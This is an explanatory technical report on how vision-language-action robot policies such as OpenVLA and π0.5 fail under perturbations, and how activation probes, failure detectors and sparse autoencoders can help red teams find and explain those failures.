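# Automated interpretability for finding failures of robot foundation models during red-teaming

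## Robot foundation models, how they fail, and how they are red-teamed

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that can control robots across many tasks. Developers train it on recordings of robots at work and, usually, on text and images from the web. The main kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements of an arm and gripper. Roboticists call the trained model a policy, a rule that chooses the robot's next action.

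Vision-language-action models (VLAs) score close to 100% on the standard simulated tests, but many fail when someone moves the camera. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for situations in which a system fails or acts unsafely. Automated interpretability could help that search by using software to do most of the analysis of the numbers inside the network.

### From a picture to a movement

The easiest VLA to understand is OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on 970,000 episodes from real robots (*OpenVLA*, 2024). An episode is one attempt at a task, from the initial scene to success or the step limit.

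OpenVLA takes in one camera image and the instruction at each time step. It receives nothing from earlier steps, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains. Two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, split the image into patches and produce a vector for each patch. SigLIP mostly captures what the image shows, and DINOv2 mostly captures spatial detail. A small network called the projector converts these vectors into the form that the language model, Llama 2, uses for words. Llama 2 processes the patches and words as one sequence, then outputs seven tokens. Tokens usually represent pieces of words, but here each represents one number in the command to the arm: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper.

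The developers turned numbers into tokens by dividing each number's range into 256 equal bins, leaving out the most extreme 1% of training values at either end. They then replaced the 256 least used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary with these bins. If the shifts along one axis span 5 cm, each bin is about 0.2 mm wide, so rounding alone would not make a gripper miss a bowl. The loop runs about six times a second on one NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card.

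Many newer policies produce continuous numbers instead. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model from the company Physical Intelligence that first writes a short subtask as text, such as "pick up the plate". A smaller set of weights, the action expert, then produces a whole chunk of upcoming movements. With o for the observation, ℓ for the overall command, ℓ̂ for the subtask and a for the chunk, the model factors as

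π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ).

The factor that produces movements does not include the command ℓ, which affects the arm only through the subtask. A wrong subtask therefore sends the arm to the wrong object even if the action expert works well. The action expert comes from the company's previous model, and *π0* (2024) gives its size as 300 million of that model's 3.3 billion parameters.

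The action expert works by flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement in small steps. In training, the procedure mixes a demonstrated chunk a with a chunk of noise ω:

x(τ) = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ω, with τ between 0 and 1.

As τ grows, the mixture moves in a straight line from the noise to the demonstrated movement, with velocity a − ω. The network learns to predict that velocity (its sign is reversed in the papers) from the mixture, the images and the subtask. At run time the policy has no demonstration, so it starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, each time computing a new velocity and moving by a tenth of it.

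NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) applies the same method to humanoid robots but separates the parts more cleanly. A vision-language model processes the image and instruction. A separate diffusion transformer takes the vectors from the language model's 12th layer and the robot's joint state, and produces 16 movements in four denoising steps. NVIDIA's researchers found that using a middle layer gave a higher success rate than using the last one, which may help others choose which layers of a policy to examine.

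OpenVLA-OFT, which appears in most of the test results below, is a retrained version of OpenVLA. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaces OpenVLA's token output with a small network that produces continuous numbers, so OpenVLA-OFT's scores do not measure the performance of a model that outputs actions as tokens.

OpenVLA assigns a probability to every bin, so an investigator can see its second choice at each step. A flow-matching policy starts from random noise, so the same scene can lead to different movements, and its internal state changes over the denoising steps as well as over time. In both designs, the investigator works with activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces at one token position and time step. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of the internals of six robot policies, lists an action expert for π0.5 with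 18 layers, each 1,024 numbers wide, and 50 movements per chunk. Over ten denoising steps, that makes 50 × 18 × 10 × 1,024, or about 9.2 million numbers per chunk, not counting the vision-language part.

### Near-perfect scores, until something moves

Most of the scores in this field come from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*LIBERO*, 2023) originally built it to study how robots that learn tasks one after another carry over what they have learned. VLA papers typically use 40 of the tasks, ten from each of four suites: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In every Spatial task, the robot must put one of two bowls on a plate, and the bowls differ only in position. The simulator checks a formula such as On(bowl, plate), and the episode succeeds once the formula is true. The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed.

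The test scenes are nearly identical to the training scenes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects and surroundings stay the same, and only the starting positions shift, by amounts too small to notice, so a policy that has memorised the demonstrations can do very well.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven things about these tasks, one at a time: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, wording, lighting, background and image noise. The final benchmark has 10,030 tasks. π0 succeeded in 94.2% of the original episodes, but in only 13.8% with the camera moved and 6.0% with the arm starting in a different pose. With the camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 56.4%, and a version of it without the wrist camera fell from 95.3% to 10.4%. Much of the full model's stability therefore came from the wrist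 camera, which the test did not move.

Some of these changes are large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. The camera can move back to twice its distance or swing around the table by as much as 75 degrees, and few people would expect a policy trained from one viewpoint to cope. But part of the camera test only turns the camera on the spot, by 2 to 10 degrees. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that the success rate of a policy trained only on the normal camera view fell from 91.1% in that view to 1.1% when the distance changed, 13.2% when the camera swung around the table, and 45.7% when it turned on the spot. The small turn alone roughly halved the success rate, which is a serious weakness.

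Rewording the instruction seemed to do less harm, but largely because OpenVLA-OFT was not using the words. The policy still succeeded in 79.5% of reworded tasks, so Fei and colleagues tried giving it no instruction at all. Its success rate on the Object suite barely changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object.

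Zhou and colleagues found much the same with other changes. After they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. Replacing the instruction with random letters produced nearly the same movement. When they moved the target object, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero on the Goal suite, while π0.5 kept a success rate of 0.38. Even small offsets sent the hand toward the old location. Their findings on wording are less clear, since they report severe sensitivity to paraphrase in one place and apparent stability, which they attribute to overfitting, in another.

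Policies from 2026 do better, though unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026), an October paper on a new training method, lists π0.5 at 85.7% across all LIBERO-Plus changes and its own method at 87.8%. In the same table, X-VLA, a 2025 policy that scores 98.1% on the original tasks, scores 23.4% when the camera moves. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies on a different set of 22 faults, including blurred or blocked cameras, false position readings and delayed commands, over 93,800 episodes. The best of the seven, π0.5, fell from 97.0% to 62.7%.

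| Policy | Test | Unchanged scenes (%) | Camera moved (%) | All changes (%) | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Plus | 76.5 | 0.8 | 15.6 | Fei and colleagues, October 2025 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO-Plus | 97.1 | 56.4 | 69.6 | Fei and colleagues, October 2025 |
| π0 | LIBERO-Plus | 94.2 | 13.8 | 53.6 | Fei and colleagues, October 2025 |
| π0, run again | LIBERO-Plus | 91.3 | 61.0 | 69.4 | *ΔWAM*, October 2026 |
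| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus | 96.9 | 75.4 | 85.7 | *ΔWAM*, October 2026 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-MOR | 97.0 | – | 62.7 | Chen and colleagues, 2026 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | LIBERO-MOR | 95.0 | – | 57.4 | Chen and colleagues, 2026 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO-MOR | 92.5 | – | 48.6 | Chen and colleagues, 2026 |

The two rows for π0 show the same policy scoring 13.8% in one run and 61.0% in another on the same benchmark with the camera moved. Differences in training or set-up can evidently matter as much as the choice of model. The totals for π0.5, 85.7% and 62.7%, differ because each is an average over the changes its benchmark's designers chose, at the strengths they chose.

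Averages also hide how each policy fails, so two policies with similar average scores can need quite different repairs. When Chen and colleagues added a distracting second instruction to the real one, OpenVLA-OFT kept 0.4% of its normal success, while five of the seven policies kept 60% or more at the mildest setting. Under motion blur, π0.5 declined as the blur increased, keeping 67.0% of its normal success under mild blur, 35.6% under medium and 0.5% under strong.

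Training on the right data can remove a weakness. With LIBERO-Plus training data, the success rate of the policy in *ZimaBlue* (September 2026) under camera changes rose from 58.1% to 95.4%. Fei and colleagues had raised a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 55.6% to 92.8% in the same way, though its score for new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. After such training, the test is less valuable because it measures how the policy handles a change that its developers prepared it for. A new design can also bring the weakness back. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (June 2026) locates objects by patches of the image, and its success rate fell by 78.8 points to 9.8% when the camera moved.

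### One missed bowl

In a task from the Spatial suite, for example, the arm might reach for the bowl, close its gripper two centimetres short of the rim, and lift nothing. The checker never detects the bowl on the plate, so the episode ends at the step limit.

That single failed episode is weak evidence of a wider problem, because a policy that starts each movement from random noise will sometimes miss in a scene it usually handles. But if the gripper closes short in 17 of 20 episodes when the camera stands 20 degrees to the left, and in 1 of 20 when the camera is in its normal place, the policy has a failure mode, which is a describable condition under which it fails consistently. Other people can test a failure mode, and an operator can act on this one by bolting the camera in its normal place.

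The cause is not yet known. The policy may have misjudged the bowl's location and closed the hand at the right time but in the wrong place, or it may have located the bowl correctly and closed the hand too early. These errors look alike on video, but the first calls for demonstrations from more viewpoints and the second for better examples of the moment of grasping. They should also lead to different failures elsewhere. A policy that misjudges the bowl's location should also misjudge the plate's, while one that closes the hand too early may do so even when the camera is correctly positioned.

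Liu and colleagues noted in 2023 that manipulation draws on several kinds of knowledge at once, which makes the cause of a failure hard to determine. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, traces successes and failures to the training demonstrations that influenced them. This could show where a fault came from without showing which computation inside the policy produces it. Agia also separates erratic failures, in which the policy's successive plans disagree, from failures of progress, in which the task stops advancing. A gripper that moves smoothly to the wrong place would not look erratic.

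Simple experiments can identify some causes of failure without examining the model's internals. Zhou and colleagues moved the object and saw the hand go to the old location, which was good evidence of memorisation. In the bowl case, a tester could block the close command for a few steps and watch whether the hand carries on to the bowl. If it does, the policy probably had the bowl's location right. Such experiments fairly challenge the need for interpretability. The best reply is that a person has to think up the right experiment for each failure mode, and a policy may have hundreds.

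### What red-teaming adds, and what it costs

A benchmark fixes its scenes in advance and averages the results. A red team can choose each scene based on the last result, and it tries to find the worst outcome and describe it well enough for someone else to reproduce. It also has to watch for harm that a success rate doesn't measure. For example, LIBERO's formula only checks that the bowl is on the plate, so an arm that knocked a glass off the table on the way would still succeed.

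The obstacle is the time and labor each trial takes, because on a real robot someone has to set up the scene, stand by, and put everything back. Many of the household tasks in the real-home tests by Black and colleagues took two to five minutes, and each task's result is an average over ten trials. With that few trials, 8 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Rare failures take many more trials to find. A tester needs 299 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a hundred episodes, which is about 15 hours at three minutes each, not counting resets.

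Simulation takes far fewer resources, but the number of combinations still limits what can be tested. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) uses 200 episodes for each score on LIBERO-PRO, so the score of a policy near 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. Chen and colleagues also used 200 episodes for each of their 66 settings, or 13,200 per policy. Testing every pair of their faults at every combination of strengths would take 2,079 settings, or 415,800 episodes per policy. Skipping the pairs is risky because Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did worse under two changes at once than expected from its results under each change alone.

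Testers might learn more from each episode by looking inside the policy. A success rate only records whether each episode succeeded. If some internal signal rises when the policy is close to missing the bowl, even a successful episode can point to a similar scene where the policy might fail, which the tester can try next.

The usual measure of how well a signal does this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Suppose two failed episodes have warning scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one failure and one success. The failure with a score of 0.9 ranks above all three successes, and the one with 0.4 ranks above two. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

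An AUROC alone does not determine how many false alarms to expect, which also depends on the alarm threshold and on how common failures are. The AUROC must also be computed on held-out episodes, meaning episodes not used to fit the method. With thousands of numbers in each activation and only a few hundred episodes, a fitting procedure will nearly always find some pattern that happens to separate past failures from past successes.

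Even a high AUROC on held-out episodes would show only that the signal predicts the failure. In the bowl case, the signal might just detect that the camera has moved. It would then predict the miss very well without showing whether the robot misjudged the location or grasped too early. Separate evidence is needed to show which explanation is correct, and to show that the failure occurs outside the scenes where the tester found it, on a real table with a real bowl.

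The practical work follows the same order, starting with recording episodes together with the policy's activations and training a probe, a small classifier, to predict failure from those activations. Researchers then break the activations down into features that a person can name, often with a sparse autoencoder. A language model can draft explanations of the failures, which researchers score against episodes the model has not seen. To test whether a named feature drives the behaviour, they change it while the policy runs and observe where and when the gripper closes. Explanations that pass these tests can guide an automated search for new scenes that cause failure. Failures found in simulation then need trials on a real robot, and further trials to measure how far each one extends to other objects, rooms and policies. Researchers need these results to judge whether the explanations helped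 a red team find anything that a plain search would have missed.

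## Recording episodes and predicting failure from activations

A probe needs examples of both success and failure, so the work starts with tasks that the policy completes only some of the time. LIBERO's Long suite (also called LIBERO-10) works well because its ten tasks are harder than those in the other three suites. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) ran OpenVLA from 50 fixed starting states on each task, and 51.6% of the 500 episodes succeeded. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) also used a second simulator, where it dropped one task because the policy almost never failed it.

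At each time step, the software saves an activation along with the movement. Someone then has to label the episodes. The simplest scheme gives each episode one label, success or failure, and applies it to every step. Gu and colleagues trained their detector, SAFE, this way. Park, Li and colleagues argue in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that such labels obscure when things go wrong. In the missed-bowl episode, most of the approach may be normal, yet every step would be labeled a failure.

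Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tried to date the failure instead. Their software looks for the first sign of trouble in a failed episode: the gripper closes on the wrong object, drops something, or makes almost no progress toward its target for 25 steps. If it finds none of these, it uses the time limit. With f for the time of failure and K for the length of the warning window, the label at step t is

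y(t) = 1 if 0 ≤ f − t ≤ K, and 0 otherwise.

The negative training examples were all steps from successful episodes and, in failed episodes, the steps more than 3K before the failure. Training left out the ambiguous steps between these and the positive examples.

The episodes must then be split into a fitting set and a test set. All steps of an episode belong in the same set, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. Splitting by task as well is a harder test, since the probe must then detect failure in a task it has never seen. Gu and colleagues held back three of the ten LIBERO tasks. They trained on 60% of the episodes from the other seven, used the remaining 40% for tuning, and repeated this with three random splits.

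### Fitting the probe

The standard probe is logistic regression, which turns an activation h(t) into a failure score between 0 and 1:

p(t) = σ(w · (h(t) − m)/s + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each number in the activation over the training steps, used to put all the numbers on the same scale. The vector w holds one weight for each number, and b is a constant. Fitting chooses w and b so that p is high on steps labelled as failure and low on the rest. A weighted sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88.

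Researchers keep the probe this simple because a large network could itself infer from raw scene information that the gripper is about to miss. A logistic probe can detect little more than a distinction the policy's layers have already computed, though the policy may not use it.

SAFE is slightly bigger. One version passes each activation through a two-layer network g and adds up the results, giving the score s(t) = σ(g(h(1))) + … + σ(g(h(t))). Every term is positive, so the score can only rise during an episode, which matters when episodes differ in length. Another version uses an LSTM, a small network that reads the activations in order and carries a memory forward. Both versions typically train in under a minute.

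### Setting the alarm

An alarm goes off when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold using only successful episodes, and it limits the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a tester has 19 successful episodes that were not used to fit the probe. The tester takes the highest score from each episode, sorts these 19 values, and sets the threshold at the 18th from the bottom. If a new successful episode comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions in that order. Two of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%.

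Gu and colleagues use a version whose threshold changes over time, following the average score of successful episodes plus a margin. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) keep the threshold constant in *VLA-FAIL* because their real tasks varied too much in length for a time-dependent one.

The limit covers only false alarms, so a score that misses nearly every failure could still satisfy it. The limit also depends on the new episodes resembling the old ones. When Gu and colleagues set thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones, SAFE's false alarm rate stayed close to the limit in two of five settings and exceeded it in the other three. Red teams deliberately pick unfamiliar scenes, so they should treat a conformal threshold as a starting point and count the false alarms themselves.

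Mahato and Ren used a cruder rule, setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of individual step scores on unaltered images. Their best probe then gave 3.32 warnings per episode. This figure is easy to misread because the rule puts about 5% of steps on unaltered images above the threshold however good the probe is, and an episode can have hundreds of steps. Some of the warnings may also have been correct, since OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images. The result is mostly a reason to calibrate on whole episodes.

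Even then, catching more failures in time means raising many more false alarms. With a threshold of 0.5, Rogers and colleagues' predictor caught 88% of failures while the robot could still recover, but it also raised an alarm in 64% of successful episodes. With a threshold of 0.9, false alarms fell to 14%, but it caught only 33% of failures in time.

### How well the probes predict

SAFE has the broadest tests. Gu and colleagues ran it on OpenVLA, π0, and π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. They compared it with monitors that use only a policy's outputs, for example by measuring how much several sampled movements differ. The table gives AUROC for the version of SAFE that adds up its scores.

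| Policy | Setting | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Best output-only monitor, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0 | LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| π0, open copy | SimplerEnv (simulator) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| π0-FAST | Real Franka arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

SAFE's AUROC on new tasks averaged 0.78 over the four simulated settings. That is useful but far from reliable, and it varied a lot with the choice of tasks. For π0 on LIBERO, the standard deviation across splits was 0.12, so the difference between 0.73 and 0.75 is not meaningful. The result on the real arm is more worrying, because an AUROC of 0.64 on new tasks is not much better than guessing. Gu and colleagues suspect that failures on their 13 varied real tasks had too little in common.

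Mahato and Ren report a much higher score on an easier task. They covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. Within the failed episodes, a logistic probe on layer 16 separated the last steps before failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. This measures how well the probe identifies when a failing episode fails, not how well it predicts which episodes will fail. The test episodes also used the same starting states and random seed as the training episodes, so they were nearly repeats. Mahato and Ren acknowledge this and claim only that the signal is present in retrospect.

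The lower score, 0.689, is the most informative result. The same probe achieved it without retraining when the images were shifted instead of covered. So the probe wasn't only detecting black rectangles, but much of its accuracy didn't carry over. In a third test, which changed the colours, OpenVLA didn't fail in any of 100 episodes. That is hard to reconcile with its 43 failures on unaltered images, and is a reason to repeat the experiment.

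*Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yang and Mokalla, presented at ICML 2026) studied π0.5 using probes that read the direction of the arm's movement and the state of the gripper from the action expert's activations. It tested whether summaries of these probes over an episode predicted failure on LIBERO. The direction probe's confidence was the strongest signal, and the gripper probes were weaker. A direction probe trained on random labels no longer predicted failure, so the signal seems to depend on what the probe reads, not just on using a probe. This is attractive for a red team because low confidence about direction suggests where to look.

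Yang and Mokalla also found that attention weights, which set how much the network draws on each part of the image, helped predict failure. However, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* reports that in models that answer questions about pictures, the shape of the attention map had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (0.001 for one measure and −0.012 for another). One of the models tested was PaliGemma, on which π0.5 is built. The tasks differ too much for the two results to contradict each other, but attention looks like the less dependable of the two signals.

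### Which layer, and which tokens

Nobody has a good rule for choosing which layer to probe. Mahato and Ren tried only three of OpenVLA's 32 layers, and their probe's scores show no clear trend, with 0.952 at layer 8, 0.801 at layer 10 and 0.972 at layer 16. SAFE reads the last layer. Rogers and colleagues used layer 0, averaging over the image tokens and over 40 time steps. Their predictor works even this close to the input, which suggests that a good part of the signal may be in the image itself.

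A probe can use only the information in the token activations it receives. Mahato and Ren kept only the activation from the last of OpenVLA's seven action tokens, which controls the gripper. If the information about a misjudged location is in the tokens that move the hand, their probe could miss it. Gu and colleagues tried the first token, the last token and the average, and chose among them based on performance on familiar tasks. This is reasonable because they did not use the new tasks to make the choice.

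The activations of flow-matching policies depend on random noise as well as on the scene. Seligmann and colleagues therefore compute the activation from the same noise sample every time, at the first denoising step. They also keep separate statistics for each position in the chunk of upcoming movements. Pooling the positions made detection worse, possibly because movements further ahead are harder to predict and produce different activations.

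### Watching the movements or the video instead

Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, so it should outperform methods that don't. VLA-FAIL, a detector by Seligmann and colleagues, offers a good comparison because it combines an internal signal with an external one and needs no examples of failure for either.

The internal signal is how unusual the current last-layer activation is compared with those from the policy's training data. With h for the activation, μ for the training mean and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers normally vary together, the squared distance is

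d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

A shift counts for more in a direction where activations normally vary little. The external signal comes from comparing consecutive plans, which overlap because these policies plan a chunk of movements, carry out part of it, and plan again. If the plans keep giving different movements for the same moments, something is probably wrong.

Seligmann and colleagues tested both signals on π0.5 and X-VLA, using six real tasks and LIBERO-Plus. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. A random ranking scores roughly the fraction of episodes that fail, so scores are comparable only within one policy and test. On LIBERO-Plus, disagreement between plans scored 0.75 for π0.5 and 0.96 for X-VLA, while activation distance scored 0.64 and 0.87. Disagreement between plans, which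 can be measured without access to the policy's internals, was more accurate for both policies, but activation distance tended to raise the alarm earlier.

Activations may still be useful, because distance from the training data measures novelty, and an unusual scene may be harmless. In tests by Gu and colleagues, a similar distance averaged 0.67 on new simulated tasks, against 0.78 for the trained probe. Plans and activations also revealed different failures on the real robot. Jerky movement showed up in the plans, while repeated attempts at the same grasp tended to show up in the activations.

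Both signals are weak when the policy smoothly does the wrong thing. Seligmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that ignores its instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did this when it reached for the soup after being asked for the tomato sauce. Its movements were probably smooth, and the scene was familiar. A video-based monitor could catch this. Agia combines a check on consecutive plans with a vision-language model that judges whether the task is progressing, but these models are slow and can only react to what is already visible.

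Mahato and Ren compared their probe with one measure of unstable actions, which scored 0.496. As they acknowledge, they did not compare it with a probe trained on the camera images alone. That comparison would matter most, because without it nobody can tell whether the activations contained any information that the images didn't.

### How a probe can succeed for the wrong reason

LIBERO stops an episode as soon as the task succeeds but runs a failing one to the step limit, so anything that grows with time will separate successes from failures. Gu and colleagues point out that a detector that only counted steps would look perfect. To prevent this, they scored all episodes of a task at the same step, set by the length of that task's shortest episode.

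Rogers and colleagues fitted a separate predictor for each time step and compared it with a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome at that step. Nearly every episode still running at the late steps ends in failure, so the baseline is almost always right there and the predictor adds little. The predictors' AUROC was 0.68 over the first 80 steps and 0.75 over steps 240 to 319, but 0.80 when all steps were pooled. The pooled figure is probably higher partly because the step number itself helps predict failure. The same effect may raise Mahato and Ren's 0.972, since an episode with no earlier sign of trouble gets its failure label at the time limit. Fitting a probe on the step number alone would show how much the activations improve on it.

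A probe can also predict failure by learning which task is running. In the episodes collected by Rogers and colleagues, OpenVLA succeeded 80% of the time at putting a book in a caddy and 12% of the time at putting two moka pots on a stove. If every moka-pot episode gets the same failure score and every book episode gets the same lower one, the AUROC over 50 episodes of each task is 0.84. This is higher than most of the results above, even though the score depends only on the task and not on how an individual episode is going.

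To control for task identity, researchers can compare failures only with successes at the same task, ideally at the same time step. Holding out whole tasks also helps, though a probe may still respond to a new task's resemblance to a hard one. Two of the SAFE results avoid this problem by design. On the real arm, Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures for every task, so task identity couldn't help predict failure. On SimplerEnv, they held out one task for each robot, so failures on the new task were compared only with successes at that same task. These two results are 0.64 and 0.85, the lowest and highest in the table for new tasks, so it's hard to know how much task identity contributes to the other results.

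SAFE predicted 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO after the first time step, when the arm had hardly moved. This result needs the same scrutiny. SAFE may have picked out starting scenes that the policy can't handle, which would be very useful to a red team, or it may only have picked out hard tasks.

The remaining problem is that failure labels can start too late. If the label in the bowl episode begins when the gripper closes on air, the probe only has to detect an empty, closed gripper, which anyone watching could see. To control for this, people can mark when they would step in, and only alarms before that point count. Gu and colleagues did this from video after the episodes were over, and SAFE often raised its alarm before the human mark for both π0 and π0-FAST. The marks are rough, because a policy that keeps missing a grasp might succeed on the next try. Mahato and Ren didn't check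 their automatic failure times by hand, and they warn that a time limit may come long after the episode could no longer succeed.

### What a red team can do with the scores

In simulation, a tester can let any episode finish and see the outcome, so predicting it is mainly useful for saving time. The first 80 steps of a 520-step episode take about 15% of the time. A tester could run many scenes for 80 steps each, then finish only those with the highest predicted-failure scores. At an AUROC of 0.68, this would select failures more often than chance but still miss many of them.

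With a threshold of 0.7, the predictor from Rogers and colleagues caught 55% of failures in time and raised an alarm in 25% of successes. If 100 out of 1,000 new episodes are going to fail, it would flag 55 of those and 225 successes. About one flagged episode in five would fail, compared with one in ten overall, and that doubling is worth having on a real robot.

Successful episodes with high scores may be even more valuable because some are near misses, though others are false alarms. To tell them apart, a tester can rerun each scene with small changes and check whether the robot fails more often than it does in scenes with low scores. The studies above measured how well their detectors raise alarms but did not test whether they help find near misses.

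The ranking can't explain the missed bowl, and the probe's weights don't help much because they are spread over thousands of numbers with no individual meaning. Rogers and colleagues rewrote the activations as a sparse set of features and fitted the predictor again. The AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the raw activations, so a red team may be able to use features that a person can name and still predict failures about as well.

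## Extracting and naming features inside a policy

Individual neurons, the numbers in a layer's activation, are hard to interpret because a policy represents more quantities than a layer has neurons. The policy spreads each quantity over several neurons that also carry parts of other quantities, which researchers call superposition. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) points out that superposition prevents anyone from finding a language model's features by inspecting one neuron at a time.

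Imagine a layer with only two neurons that has to represent three facts: the arm is approaching the bowl, the gripper will close next, and the gripper is holding the bowl. Each fact gets its own direction of length 1:

approaching = (0.8, 0.6), closing next = (0.6, −0.8), holding = (−1, 0).

If "approaching" has strength 1 and "closing next" has strength 0.5, the activation is 1·(0.8, 0.6) + 0.5·(0.6, −0.8) = (1.1, 0.2). The first neuron's 1.1 is the sum of 0.8 from "approaching" and 0.3 from "closing next", and nobody could recover those parts from the 1.1 alone.

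### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the directions and estimates how strongly each one is present. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths f, one for each of m features, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

f(x) = ReLU(W·x + b)

x̂ = c + f₁(x)·u₁ + … + fₘ(x)·uₘ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each u is a feature's direction, with length 1, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise the loss

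L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x) + … + fₘ(x)).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The training needs no labelled data.

In the two-neuron example, let b and c be zero and let the rows of W be the three directions. For the activation (1.1, 0.2), the encoder computes 1, 0.5 and −1.1, and ReLU turns the last into 0. The strengths are (1, 0.5, 0), and the decoder rebuilds (1.1, 0.2) exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.15. Reducing the first two strengths by 0.05 each would lower the loss to 0.145, so the penalty makes the SAE slightly understate every nonzero strength.

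The example stops working if "approaching" and "holding" both have strength 1. The activation is then (−0.2, 0.6), and the encoder gives each only 0.2. Two neurons can represent three facts here because "approaching" and "holding" rarely occur together.

Many researchers replace the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) kept the 100 largest of 2,048 strengths in the vision-language backbone of π0.5. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) used the penalty and set λ so that 40 to 50 of 16,384 features were active for a typical OpenVLA vector.

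A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a layer's activations accurately and still lose information the policy needs. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested this by replacing a layer's activations with their reconstructions while the policy ran. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, yet the success rate fell from 68.0% to zero. At the last layer, the success rate fell to 34.8%. π0.5's success rate stayed above 95% at every layer they tried.

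Jin and colleagues think small errors make OpenVLA choose the wrong movement bins, after which the arm tends to stall. The stalling may have another cause. Ahmed and colleagues found two tokens in OpenVLA with vectors far longer than the rest, and left them out of their SAE. An SAE that includes such tokens could capture most of the variance by reconstructing them well and the other tokens badly. That would fit with only 3.1% of Jin and colleagues' features at layer 16 ever being active.

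### Choosing what the SAE learns from

The three studies made different choices, so their features are not directly comparable even for the same policy.

| Choice | Swann and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA layers | 0, 8, 16, 24, 31 | 20 | 0, 16, 24, 31 (mainly 31) |
| One vector for each | time step (average of all tokens) | token | token |
| Features, OpenVLA | 2,048 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
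| Features, π0.5 backbone | 2,048 | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Episodes | mostly training demonstrations | the policy's own, successful and failed | the policy's own |
| Source of meaning | a person views the episodes | a fixed list of concepts | events in the arm's path |

The choice of layer matters because layers represent different things. Swann and colleagues found the clearest features in layers 5 and 11 of π0.5's backbone. Features in the first layer looked much like the input, and those in the action expert followed phases of movement. Ahmed and colleagues compared three layers of LingBot-VLA, another policy with an action expert, and kept the one in which they could name the most concepts. Jin and colleagues chose OpenVLA's last layer because it was the only one where the policy still worked reasonably often when run on reconstructed activations.

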